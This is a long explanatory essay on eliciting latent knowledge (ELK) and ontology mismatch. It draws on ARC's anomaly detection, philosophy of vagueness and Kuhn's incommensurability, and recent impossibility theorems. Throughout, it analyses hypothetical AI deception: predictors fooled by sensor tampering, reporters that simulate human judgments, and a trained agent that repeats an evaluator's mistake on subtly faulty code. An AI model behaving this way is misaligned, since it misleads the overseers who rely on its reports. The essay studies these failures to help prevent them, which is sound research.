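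In the third case, people ask an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't require an answer to "Is that really a strawberry?", because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. But they do want a clear answer about where the object came from. If the AI used methods people can't understand, it could say that something beyond their understanding happened. Someone who wants a strawberry picked from a plant can ask about the plant, then the seed it grew from, and so on. An ordinary history eventually leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

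In the last case, Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because a machine nudged one of his neurons. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, since people have no better account of such choices even without a machine. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, people expect Bob to say "Paris" because he learned it and is answering honestly. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have answered and works out the answer itself, it would be wrong to say he answered because he learned it in school.

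### Normal for the normal reason

In each case, Christiano and colleagues set aside the disputed word and ask whether things look normal for the normal reason. A chair normally looks the same from one minute to the next because nothing happens to it, and people on camera look well because they are well and the camera works. The alternative explanations require someone to make things look normal. If moving pictures replaced the people, for example, the screen could show almost anything, so it would show ordinary life only if someone deliberately arranged it.

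*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this criterion into a strategy similar to the search for gliders. Researchers would find an explanation, π, of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond when nobody has tampered, then check whether π also accounts for each new forecast. ARC applies this to a thief who leaves a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because their arrangement is stable under small disturbances. The theft is a huge disturbance that the thief engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged, so π does not apply, and researchers can establish this without deciding whether the replica is "the diamond".

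A predictor may have many reasons for forecasting a safe-looking diamond, and some tampering may slip into the training data. In the simplest version, *N* separate reasons have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, and researchers believe that the bad ones make up at most a share ε of the total. They call a set of reasons *S* plausibly good if

Σ *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − ε)(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N).

They then flag a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

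As an invented example, suppose that in 90% of cases the diamond looks safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9% because a lock stopped a thief, and in 0.1% because of tampering. Let ε be 1%. The first two reasons together cover 99.9% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set that excludes tampering, and the test flags tampering. No plausibly good set can leave out the lock, so the test accepts the lock. But if the lock had stopped a thief in only 0.5% of cases, and nobody had tried to steal the diamond in 99.4%, the test would flag the lock too.

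ARC considers this a severe problem, because people will want a capable system to do new things. A reader called Vaniver objected that a new cancer drug can't cure anyone for the normal reason if no drug has cured cancer before. Paul Christiano (2022) replied that the patient may be healthy for a new reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy. The test then has to check for the normal reason at the right point in the chain of causes. ARC suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the latest event that affects both. Even an unusual defence, if it succeeds, affects both sensors by keeping the diamond in place, whereas tampering does not. As of 2022, ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanation.

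Ramana Kumar pointed out another way an ontology mismatch could undermine the test. The predictor, whose workings π describes, may depend on a diamond-like concept that people would reject if they understood it. In that case, π might still explain the forecast after the diamond was gone. Christiano accepted that the model could be arbitrarily strange, but doubted that this failure was possible. The test needs only one explanation that covers the training cases and fails on the new one. He asked for a concrete example and said his view was tentative.

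Christiano had some evidence from mathematics that distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. If *n* is a prime number, *x*ⁿ and *x* always leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Some other numbers, such as 561, also pass this check, but for an unrelated reason. A small change to the check distinguishes them from primes. Christiano knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly distinct but could not be distinguished efficiently, though he had no general argument that an efficient method must always exist.

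Experiments can avoid the question of what counts as normal by defining it in advance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) trained language models to behave normally in some cases and anomalously in others, then trained detectors on easy, correctly labelled examples. This is a sensible way to score detectors, but it provides little evidence about cases like the cancer drug, where people have to decide which kind of novelty matters.

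### Answers that hold however people draw the line

A question can have a partly definite answer even if it contains a vague word. Fine proposes evaluating a vague sentence under every acceptable way of making its words completely precise. The sentence is true if it is true on all of these precise readings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism.

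Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is neither true nor false, because some ways of sharpening the colour words make it pink and others make it red. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening makes it both, and "the blob is pink or red" is true, because every sharpening makes it one or the other. If a reporter only added a third answer, "indefinite", for simple statements, it could not infer from two indefinite answers that the "and" statement is false and the "or" statement is true.

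Suppose the chair has ten pieces and someone has replaced five. Precise rules for what counts as "the same chair" might require anywhere from three to eight original pieces. With five left, it is the same chair under the rules that require three, four or five, and a different chair under the others. "It is the same chair" is therefore neither true nor false. But "The chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is false whichever rule people choose. This is why Christiano and colleagues can demand a definite answer about what happened to the chair and leave open whether it is the same one.

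The method does not determine which sharpenings are acceptable. Some people think that a chair survives the gradual replacement of all its pieces, and if their rule is acceptable, the method gives no definite answer even for a chair with ten new pieces. The limits of what is acceptable are also vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that putting a buffer zone between true and false only moves the problem, because the zone needs boundaries too. An ontology mismatch adds a practical difficulty, since a reporter must be able to evaluate each sharpening in the predictor's variables.

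A simpler option is for the reporter to answer "ambiguous". A planner could then choose only plans for which the answer to "Is the diamond safe?" is a clear yes. It could keep the original diamond intact, so it would not need an answer about a rebuilt one. There is a separate dispute about whether such a reporter needs a true boundary to learn from.

Training this reporter brings back the problem of labels. People tend to label a case ambiguous when they are unsure, and they may be unsure because the footage hides something. A human simulator would learn to answer "ambiguous" whenever a person would be puzzled, even if the predictor already represented the fact that a thief took the stone. People also give up too soon on questions that have answers. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, though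 the question sounds like a matter of taste.

### Are narrow questions enough?

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough for safety, since any doubt about whether people are alive and well would be a sign of trouble. They add that if AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, people can leave hard questions, such as what the distant future should be like, to their future selves.

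They sketch how a system could choose actions on this basis. A person compares possible versions of themselves one day ahead and decides which they would trust to make further decisions. If one version has eaten and the other has missed a meal, the person will probably prefer the first. The chosen version makes the same kind of choice about the next day, and so on. After many steps, a much wiser successor judges the system's actions. Each person only has to judge one day ahead, by answering questions they already understand. The AI has to predict roughly what the successors would want, including that they would not want to lose control of their future.

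A system that searches over plans could find borderline cases much more often than they occur by chance. Suppose one plan in a million keeps people "alive and well" by keeping them in pleasant, almost continuous sleep, and these plans use the fewest resources. A person choosing plans at random would rarely find one, but a search through a hundred million plans would find about a hundred. If the search also favors plans that use fewer resources, it will tend to choose them.

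Rejecting every ambiguous plan is a good but incomplete reply, because the search would then push towards the boundary of what counts as *clearly* well, which is also vague. The normal-reason test could add a safety margin by checking whether people look well because they are living ordinary lives, though a wide margin would also exclude real improvements. Christiano and colleagues' claim still holds, but it now depends on the reporter identifying ambiguity even when a search is looking for its mistakes, which is harder than answering clear questions correctly.

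Words such as "manipulated" and "consented" cause more trouble because they are vague in ordinary life. Advertisements, sales talks and advice from friends all influence people in ways that may or may not count as manipulation. An unclear case doesn't always mean that something has gone badly wrong, and a planner that avoided every such case would have to prevent almost all conversation.

Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow questions can't detect subtle manipulation. A narrow reporter may treat a plan as chance if it is too clever for people to understand. In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides to spend their life making paperclips and sees nothing wrong with their own reasoning.

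*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes handling manipulation without defining it, by comparing the many advertisements the person could have seen. Beforehand, the person has no strong preference among them. If almost every resulting future self thinks a world of paperclips is bad, the system should give little weight to the one who approves. But good reasoning may also depend on unusual conditions. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, the sane future self would be the exception. The report therefore proposes favouring, by default, conditions like those people are adapted to. It also acknowledges that the system would have to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may require more than a solution to narrow ELK. This makes the plan for manipulation much less certain than the report's argument about whether people are alive and well.

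### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong has worked on getting AI systems to extend human concepts to cases where those concepts become unclear. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. It is meant to solve "model splintering", in which features or concepts shift as the world changes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places these changes on a continuum, from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in the whole ontology, where it may be unclear what to do.

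*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* describes a plan in which a system first keeps every way of extending its reward data that is consistent with training, then chooses a safe one. The initial test used pictures of lions in the desert and huskies in the snow. A classifier trained on these pictures could be sorting by animal or by background, and its label for a husky in the desert would show which. The goal at this stage is to produce both classifiers, so that the right one is among the candidates.

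This resembles supervaluationism, since an answer shared by every candidate does not depend on which candidate people choose. But the candidates can't include every function that fits the data. The 1,024 functions in the earlier example split evenly on every unlabelled state, so none of those states would get a unanimous answer. The method must therefore exclude contrived candidates, as the complexity penalties did.

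The pictures also test the easy end of Armstrong's continuum. Everyone knows that a husky in the desert is a husky, so the classifier only has to find a concept that people apply without difficulty. His sequence *Concept Extrapolation* gives the much harder example of defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. The discussion of *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly doing what a human wants* includes the argument that any AI capable of science must detect and handle model splintering, partly by finding experiments that distinguish the possibilities. Such experiments could help a system revise its concept of an atom, because a better concept makes better predictions. But they wouldn't determine whether someone is the same person after machines have replaced all their neurons, because people who disagree about that can expect the same observations.

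## What does incommensurability between scientific theories show about translation?

Scientists have often replaced one set of concepts with another, so the history of science contains real ontology mismatches between groups of people. In 1962, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend separately argued that some old theories can't be fully expressed in the terms of the theories that replaced them. They called such theories "incommensurable", a term from geometry for lengths that can't both be whole multiples of the same unit, such as the side and diagonal of a square.

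According to Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, both arguments held that the meanings of words such as "force", "mass" and "element" often changed along with the theory, and that nobody could then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Kuhn's original version also covered changes in which problems scientists thought worth solving and in what they saw when they looked at an experiment. He even wrote that supporters of rival theories work in different worlds, though he admitted that he couldn't explain exactly what he meant.

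Feyerabend limited his claim to universal theories, such as Newtonian mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he held that predictions derived from two incommensurable theories can neither agree nor conflict logically with each other. Even a seemingly neutral report like "The ball fell down" means different things in different theories. An Aristotelian means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a Newtonian means that gravity pulled it towards the Earth's centre of mass.

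Neither philosopher concluded that people can't compare such theories. Feyerabend's example was Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Einstein predicted the statistics of this jiggling from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, while the older thermodynamics could not explain the jiggling. Physicists could therefore prefer the molecular theory without translating either theory into the other. People can judge a predictor by its forecasts in the same way, so its success is no evidence that anyone can translate its concepts.

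### Ptolemy's planets

Kuhn later concentrated on how theories sort things into kinds. Howard Sankey argues in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) that the final version of incommensurability has little in common with the original. McDowell (2025) disagrees, arguing that Kuhn always meant incommensurability to be local, affecting some groups of terms but not the rest of the language. Either way, the later version is more precise and easier to apply to a trained model.

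Kuhn's argument for incommensurability rests on what he called the no-overlap principle, which says that two kinds in the same theory can't share members unless one kind includes the other. For example, all dogs are mammals, but no dog is a cat. Ptolemy's planets were the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, all of which he thought circled the Earth. Copernicus removed the sun and moon and added the Earth. The two lists share five members, but neither includes the other, so one theory can't contain both kinds. "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the sun is a planet.

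A Copernican can still work out which bodies Ptolemy would have called planets. They are the bright bodies that, seen from Earth, move against the stars. This rule is a function from one ontology to the other, like the function that turns a predictor's coordinates into "in the vault". It gives Ptolemy's answer for any body he knew.

In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn allows additions like this but calls them peculiar, comparing them to "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. We can define "grue", but we shouldn't expect emeralds examined after that date to be blue just because every emerald so far has been grue. Similarly, knowing that a body moves against the stars doesn't tell a Copernican what it orbits. The definition picks out the right bodies but doesn't support the expectations that made "planet" useful to Ptolemy.

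ELK doesn't require those expectations to survive. A reporter only has to answer a person's questions correctly, and it can do so even if the person's word doesn't match a useful category in the predictor's model. Two ontologies could therefore be incommensurable in Kuhn's sense and still have a direct translator for many narrow questions.

### Dephlogisticated air

A term that belongs to a false theory is harder to translate. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released phlogiston into the air, and that a flame in a closed jar went out once the air could hold no more. When Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury in 1774, he collected the gas we now call oxygen, and a candle burned unusually brightly in it. He concluded that the gas could absorb more phlogiston than ordinary air because it had so little to begin with, and called it "dephlogisticated air".

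Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" can't be translated as "oxygen" everywhere, because there is no phlogiston and so no gas fits the description "air without its phlogiston". Philip Kitcher argued in *Theories, Theorists, and Theoretical Change* (1978) that the term could refer to different things on different occasions, depending on what led Priestley to use it. When Priestley reported breathing dephlogisticated air, he was talking about the gas he had collected, so the term referred to oxygen and the report could be true. The term referred to nothing when he meant whatever is left after removing phlogiston from air.

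One function per word may therefore not be enough for a reporter. "Is there dephlogisticated air in this flask?" has a good answer if the person asking wants to know about the gas Priestley collected. "How much phlogiston did the candle release?" can only be answered by describing what really happened. As with the earlier question about miasma, the right answer depends on what the person is using the word to explain. The reporter would need to know why people say what they say, which is also most of what a human simulator needs.

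Kuhn thought Kitcher's method left something out. He distinguished translating an old theory from interpreting it, which means learning to understand it on its own terms. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* concludes that interpretation is possible and essential, while translation is neither. Suppose Priestley says that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air because the air has lost its phlogiston. Under Kitcher's method, the first half refers to oxygen and the second half refers to nothing. A modern reader learns which parts were right but can't see why the whole sentence seemed like an explanation to Priestley.

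Kitcher's supporters can reply that comparing theories doesn't require this kind of understanding. As Raatikainen explains, several philosophers have argued that two theories can be compared if their words refer to the same things, even if the meanings have changed. Kuhn replied that reference changes too. Chemists in 1750 treated being liquid as essential to water, whereas "H₂O" also covers ice and steam, so "H₂O" isn't an exact translation of their word "water". But Kuhn conceded that "liquid H₂O" refers to nearly the same samples. The modern phrase is longer and combines two properties that those chemists didn't separate, but it would be adequate for someone who only wanted to know whether a bucket contained water.

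### Newton's mass

Sometimes two modern concepts fit an old word equally well. In special relativity, a body's rest mass, *m*, is the mass measured by someone moving along with it. Its relativistic mass also depends on its speed, *v*:

relativistic mass = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. For a 1 kg body moving at 0.6*c*, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the relativistic mass is 1.25 kg.

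Newton used one word, "mass", where physicists now distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. He believed that a body's mass doesn't change with its speed and that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. No single quantity in modern physics satisfies both beliefs.

| Newton's belief | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Mass doesn't change with speed | True | False |
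| Momentum is mass × velocity | False | True |

At 0.6*c*, the body's momentum is 0.75 kg·*c*, which is its relativistic mass times its velocity. Its rest mass times its velocity is only 0.6 kg·*c*.

Hartry Field used this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that Newton's term "mass" partially referred to both quantities and didn't determinately refer to either. A statement about mass is then true if it holds for both quantities and false if it holds for neither, much as Fine later treated vague words. "This body's mass is more than 0.9 kg" is true of the body moving at 0.6*c*. "Its mass is more than 1.1 kg" is neither true nor false, because Newton's use of the word doesn't determine whether the mass is 1 kg or 1.25 kg.

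Other philosophers think "mass" has referred to the same thing since Newton. One could argue that this thing is rest mass, because rest mass belongs to the body itself and is what most physicists now mean by "mass". These are reasons for us to prefer rest mass, but it is less clear that they settle what Newton meant.

The dispute makes almost no difference at ordinary speeds. For a 1 kg object moving at 300 metres per second, the two masses differ by about half a billionth of a gram. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging whether a term in physics refers by whether its referent can be specified within the range where the theory is accurate. This is a sensible way to defend the success of old theories, but it helps less with ELK, where people need answers outside the range where their labels are reliable.

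Kuhn's account of how students learn the word "mass" shows that the people supplying the labels might also disagree. Some students could first learn Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), measure mass by how strongly a body resists acceleration, and then discover the law of gravity by experiment. Others could learn the law of gravity first, measure mass by gravitational attraction, and then discover the second law by experiment. Kuhn points out that both groups would apply "mass" to the same things and accept the same laws, so nobody would notice the difference.

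The difference would matter if, as Kuhn imagines, astronomers found that the Moon's orbit doesn't move as Newton's theory predicts. Students who learned the second law as part of the meaning of "mass" could consider changing the law of gravity but would feel bound to keep the second law. Students who started with the law of gravity would feel bound to keep it and could consider changing the second law instead.

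If a body's resistance to acceleration and its gravitational attraction ever implied different masses, the two groups might disagree about its mass. A reporter trained on their earlier labels would have no single human concept to translate into. Kuhn admits that real students learn from a mixture of examples, so few people would fit entirely into either group. But his argument identifies a source of uncertainty that would remain even if researchers understood the predictor perfectly.

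### Learning a language without translating it

Donald Davidson saw something self-defeating in the idea of incommensurability. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he pointed out that Kuhn describes the concepts of past scientists very well in modern English. If we can say how two sets of concepts differ, we must already have a common way to describe both. And if we couldn't translate any of someone's speech, we would have little reason to think it was a language.

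Davidson also doubted that partial failures of translation could show that concepts differ. When a chemist says something that sounds false, we can often explain it either by an unusual meaning or by a mistaken belief, as with the speaker who called moissanite a diamond. We therefore can't sharply distinguish a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

Kuhn replied that learning a language is different from translating it. Aristotle's word for "motion", for example, covers any change between two end points, including the growth of a plant. This English explanation helps a reader learn Aristotle's concept, but it is too long to substitute for the word every time, and the reader has to learn related words as well. Kuhn accepted that a person can, with enough effort and imagination, understand anything said in another language, but he denied that the person must then be able to translate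 it. A historian of physics becomes bilingual and has to keep track of which language is in use.

Davidson's first objection is convincing against total incommensurability but much less so against Kuhn's local version, because a historian who shares most of an old author's vocabulary can identify the few terms that don't fit. The objection is also weaker when applied to a predictor. If a predictor forecasts events that we can't, we can recognise that it has learned something without interpreting any of its variables. We could therefore discover unfamiliar knowledge without first translating it, although this doesn't show that the predictor's concepts are untranslatable.

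Being bilingual would not solve ELK, though. The labeller in the counterexample to imitative generalization has learned the predictor's model but can't connect it to the old human one. A historian who knows both Aristotle's and Newton's vocabularies can look at a falling stone and describe it in either. The labeller can't look inside the vault and has only the predictor's description, which must be translated into human terms to work out whether the diamond is there.

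Still, Kuhn's examples suggest that this translation might be easier than most. Students need words for physical objects and their positions before they can start learning Newton's theory, and those words don't depend on the theory. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian disagree about why a ball fell but would usually agree that it is on the floor. "The diamond is on its pedestal" belongs to this shared vocabulary. Feyerabend would say that even these words change meaning with the theory, but that matters little to the vault's owner if people on both sides always apply them to the same situations.

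### How far does the analogy reach?

Rao Pärnpuu applied these ideas to AI in a master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016). Pärnpuu considers how an agent could keep the same goal after changing its model of the world, and argues that this is several problems of different difficulty. In the easiest cases, bridge laws connect the old terms to the new ones. For example, suppose the old model contains the law that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature. Bridge laws identify temperature with the average energy of the molecules' motion and pressure with the force of their impacts on the walls. The old law then follows because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

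Pärnpuu's intermediate cases involve concepts such as pain, which many different physical states can produce. Humans and chimpanzees may have different brain states when in pain, so an agent that identified pain with one of these states would miss the other. More observations might help, but they can't guarantee that the agent has found every relevant state. In ELK terms, a translation may exist but have a very long list of conditions.

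Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case. An agent that replaces Newton's physics with Einstein's has to reinterpret "mass", and any goal that mentions mass may change. He argues that neither bridge laws nor more data is enough here, and that the agent needs some understanding of the theories behind the concepts. He does not say what this understanding would consist of, so researchers are left without a way to test for the difficulty or overcome it.

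Pärnpuu's main example is also less serious than this ranking suggests. An agent told to keep a lorry's load below 1,000 kg could adopt relativity without changing its behaviour, because both kinds of mass are practically equal at the speed of a lorry. The goal becomes ambiguous only at speeds no lorry could reach. The example shows that a goal can lack an exact translation, but not that this would affect what the agent does.

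Wentworth and Lorell ask when a scientific concept is guaranteed to carry over to any later theory. Their theorem on natural latents gives conditions that mass fits well. Suppose a physicist measures an object's mass in two separate sets of low-speed collisions. Either set reveals the mass to good accuracy, and once the mass is known, the results of one set provide almost no further information about the other. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about these experiments, and whose own variables explain what the two sets have in common, must therefore contain enough information to recover the measured value.

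Rest mass and relativistic mass both satisfy this requirement, because at low speeds they are almost equal. The theorem explains why physicists could keep using Newton's figures after Einstein, but it doesn't determine which quantity Newton's word "mass" refers to at 0.6*c*.

Trained models also differ from scientific theories in ways that could make translation easier or harder. Historians have only what past scientists left behind, so they can't settle what Newton's term "mass" tracked, but researchers can run a model on new inputs and change its internal variables. If a model had a variable that behaved like mass, they could simulate a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6*c* and see whether the variable rose to 1.25 kg. This would settle what the model's variable tracks, but not what a person means by "mass", since that person may never have thought about such speeds.

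Language models have also learned from human writing that includes explanations of old theories, so they can discuss phlogiston as Priestley did or in modern terms. In one sense they are already bilingual. But Kuhn's bilinguals can communicate only if everyone knows which vocabulary is in use. Christiano and colleagues worry that as models become harder to understand, it will be less clear whether their words express their own beliefs or predict what a person would say. A model could use human vocabulary fluently but make its forecasts in another. A predictor trained only on camera footage would not start with the human vocabulary.

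Scientific revolutions are also a biased sample of possible ontologies. People invented both the old and the new theories and taught them to students, so people's ability to learn these theories is only weak evidence that they could learn concepts produced by gradient descent. This fits the judgment of Christiano and colleagues that a deep change in physics is a useful but unlikely example of ontology mismatch.

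A model need not contain anything like a theory. Kuhn's no-overlap principle applies to kinds that support laws, but Vafa and colleagues' orbit network seemed to rely on many separate rules of thumb. Such a network might have no kinds that conflict with ours, so the obstacle Kuhn described would not arise. But it would also lack much of what makes an unfamiliar theory learnable. As a graduate student, Kuhn found parts of Aristotle's physics absurd. They suddenly made sense when he reinterpreted several central words together, because Aristotle's ideas supported one another. A person learning a loose collection of rules might understand each one and still be unable to guess the next.

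## Does ontology mismatch make the worst case unsolvable?

A reporter might still translate from a predictor's unfamiliar rules even if people could never learn them. Solving ELK in the worst case would require a single training method that produces an honest reporter whatever the predictor's internal structure.

Christiano and colleagues require the resulting system to be competitive with an ordinary one that has no safeguard, and to answer questions in natural language without ever giving an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

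*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has no formal definition of knowledge, so it lists features that would make a counterexample to a training method convincing. The question should be about something in the world that people understand, such as whether a diamond has been stolen. The model should be able to predict how people use the relevant words, and it should forecast well partly because something in its computation tracks the diamond. If its answer is still that a stolen diamond is safe, the training method has failed. A false answer doesn't count as a failure if the model's prediction about the diamond was also wrong.

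The worst case is solvable if

some method *T* works for every predictor *P*,

and unsolvable if

for every method *T*, there is some predictor *P* on which *T* fails.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls ELK unsolved in the worst case because ARC could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of. Those failures show only that the strategies ARC considered don't work in the worst case. They also involve different predictors, so a combination of methods might succeed where each one fails alone. For example, a complexity penalty fails when the translator is long, while a penalty on reporters that fit many predictors fails when the predictor has a short description.

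In December 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. His co-authors had different views. At first, they thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published the report, several penalties seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure any fundamental difficulty existed.

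They thought ontology identification might be half of the remaining difficulty or only a twentieth. The other main difficulty they saw was learned optimisation, in which training produces a predictor that pursues its own goals. Solving ontology identification might therefore leave most of ELK unsolved. But because ontology identification is a special case of ELK, a proof that it is impossible in the worst case would show that ELK is too.

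### Could a translator extend itself without limit?

In 2022, ARC's request for feedback prompted an argument that nobody could automate ontology identification using a finite set of labels from a narrow range of cases. Suppose the question is "Is the diamond in the vault?" and the labels come from easy cases, such as plans that use only one of the vault's machines. People can answer these cases perfectly and can recognise which cases are easy. The argument requires two things of an automatic method:

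- **Safety:** its reporter never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may say "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- **Generalisation:** its reporter says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The safety requirement rules out a reporter that guesses, and the generalisation requirement rules out one that memorises the labels and answers "no" to everything else. The method has to succeed only when some simple function of the predictor's internal values would meet both requirements.

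Researchers could then apply the method repeatedly. Since every "yes" is correct, they can add the new cases to the labelled set, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and look for another reporter. The combined system outputs "yes" whenever any of its reporters does. If researchers can always find a suitable predictor, they can continue until the system outputs "yes" in every case where that is correct, even if the method guarantees only one new case per round. With 1,000 labelled cases of a safe diamond and a million such cases in total, this could take 999,000 rounds.

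The argument's proponents found this result implausible. People have to decide how to extend their concepts to unfamiliar situations, and their decisions depend on what they value. The labels contained only factual answers about easy cases, so it is unclear where the system would have learned those values.

The proponents give the example of surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules. Its organs would all be in good condition, but the dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. Moving or rotating the dog would not harm it in this way, and a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. A system asked whether the dog is healthy would have to account for the effect of mirroring on dogs, or at least decline to answer.

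The argument's proponents presented it as a step towards a possible impossibility result. It is not a proof, because they found no contradiction in the idea of such a system and did not show that the repeated process would always reach every case.

One objection is that not every case needs to have a correct answer, since a reporter could answer some hard cases and call the rest ambiguous. The proponents argue that anyone who rejects their conclusion must give up the true boundary between "yes" and "no", the safety guarantee or the ability to generalise. They don't see what the safety guarantee could mean without a true boundary. They also argue that a system can't know when to stop extending a concept unless it understands people's values.

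The objection seems right for narrow ELK. "Never say yes when the answer is no" makes sense for all the clear cases even if other cases have no answer. The argument begins by restricting the question to cases with an objective answer. If researchers keep that restriction, the process can stop when it runs out of clear cases, but if they drop it, there is little reason to expect that they will always find a suitable predictor. The dog example is still a problem because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules might think "Is the dog healthy?" was a clear question.

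The safety requirement is also stricter than ELK's. If the predictor has high confidence that the diamond is safe but is wrong, an honest reporter still answers "yes". If researchers added that answer to their labels, they would train later reporters on a false label. Even if each round had only a 0.1% chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of having none in 1,000 independent rounds would be about 37%. So a solution to ELK would not automatically provide a system that can extend itself without limit.

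The argument also does not depend on an ontology mismatch. It would apply equally to a predictor with a variable for the diamond, because the difficulty comes from what people mean by their own concepts in new situations.

### An impossibility theorem with shared variables

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about ELK using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score the agent is trained to maximise. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when making that decision.

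In the main example, an AI reads a weather report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it. But the developers see only the same report. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the training score, because the developers can't reward an answer for matching something they don't observe.

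A separate diagram represents the agent's beliefs. If *P*_A is the probability according to those beliefs, *Y* is the variable in the question and *o* is what the agent observes, an answer *y* is honest when

*P*_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other possible answer *y*′.

An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes his linesmen took bribes, so he ignores their accurate signals and disallows a valid goal. His decision is honest but not truthful. Another of their theorems shows that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train for honesty.

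The difficulty comes from the evaluator, who judges which answers are true. Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that gets the best possible score is an evaluation simulator, because an agent scores higher by repeating a predictable mistake than by giving its own best guess.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For instance, an engineer might label simple programs perfectly but miss a subtle fault in a program designed to hide it. The agent's goal could be to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would conclude. Both goals lead to the same answers on the training programs, so either earns a perfect score. On the deceptive program, an agent with the second goal repeats the engineer's mistake. A training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents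 with equal scores may produce this agent.

A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The proof shows that some dishonest agent gets a perfect score. The theorem then relies mainly on indifference, which means that training could produce any agent with a perfect score, including the dishonest one. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution needs some reason other than the training score for training to produce the honest agent.

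The theorem is slightly narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes it as ruling out any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour and produces an honest agent with certainty. But an algorithm that always chose the simplest rule consistent with the feedback would depend only on behaviour without being indifferent, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training *may* produce a dishonest agent. That is enough to rule out an indifferent strategy in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues had already rejected such strategies using the human simulator. They thought a solution would probably need to use more than the reporter's behaviour.

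### What would a mismatch add?

Both theorems assume that the predictor and people share variables and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously, so the impossibility doesn't come from ontology mismatch. The result would still hold without these assumptions, because a worst-case method must also work on predictors that share people's variables.

Ontology mismatch would make honesty harder to define. If the predictor has no variable *Y*, *P*_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) is undefined. A natural fix is to add up the probabilities of all the predictor's states that a translation function *f* maps to *y*, as in the earlier example of the robber's pack. The honest answer then depends on how *f* groups the states. Suppose the predictor gives a 40% chance that the diamond is in the vault, 35% that it is in a robber's pack and 25% that it is out of the country. If the person's variable has these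 three values, the honest best guess is "in the vault". If it has only the values "in the vault" and "elsewhere", the best guess is "elsewhere", at 60%. Asking for probabilities instead of a best guess would avoid this problem, but the probabilities would still be wrong if *f* mapped states to where people believe the diamond is instead of where it actually is.

A mismatch could also defeat strategies that aren't indifferent. For example, a preference for short reporters may stop favouring honesty once translation takes a long function. Showing that mismatch makes the worst case unsolvable would require a proof that every competitive method, including those that examine the predictor's internals, fails on some predictor. Neither the theorems nor the 2022 argument proves this.

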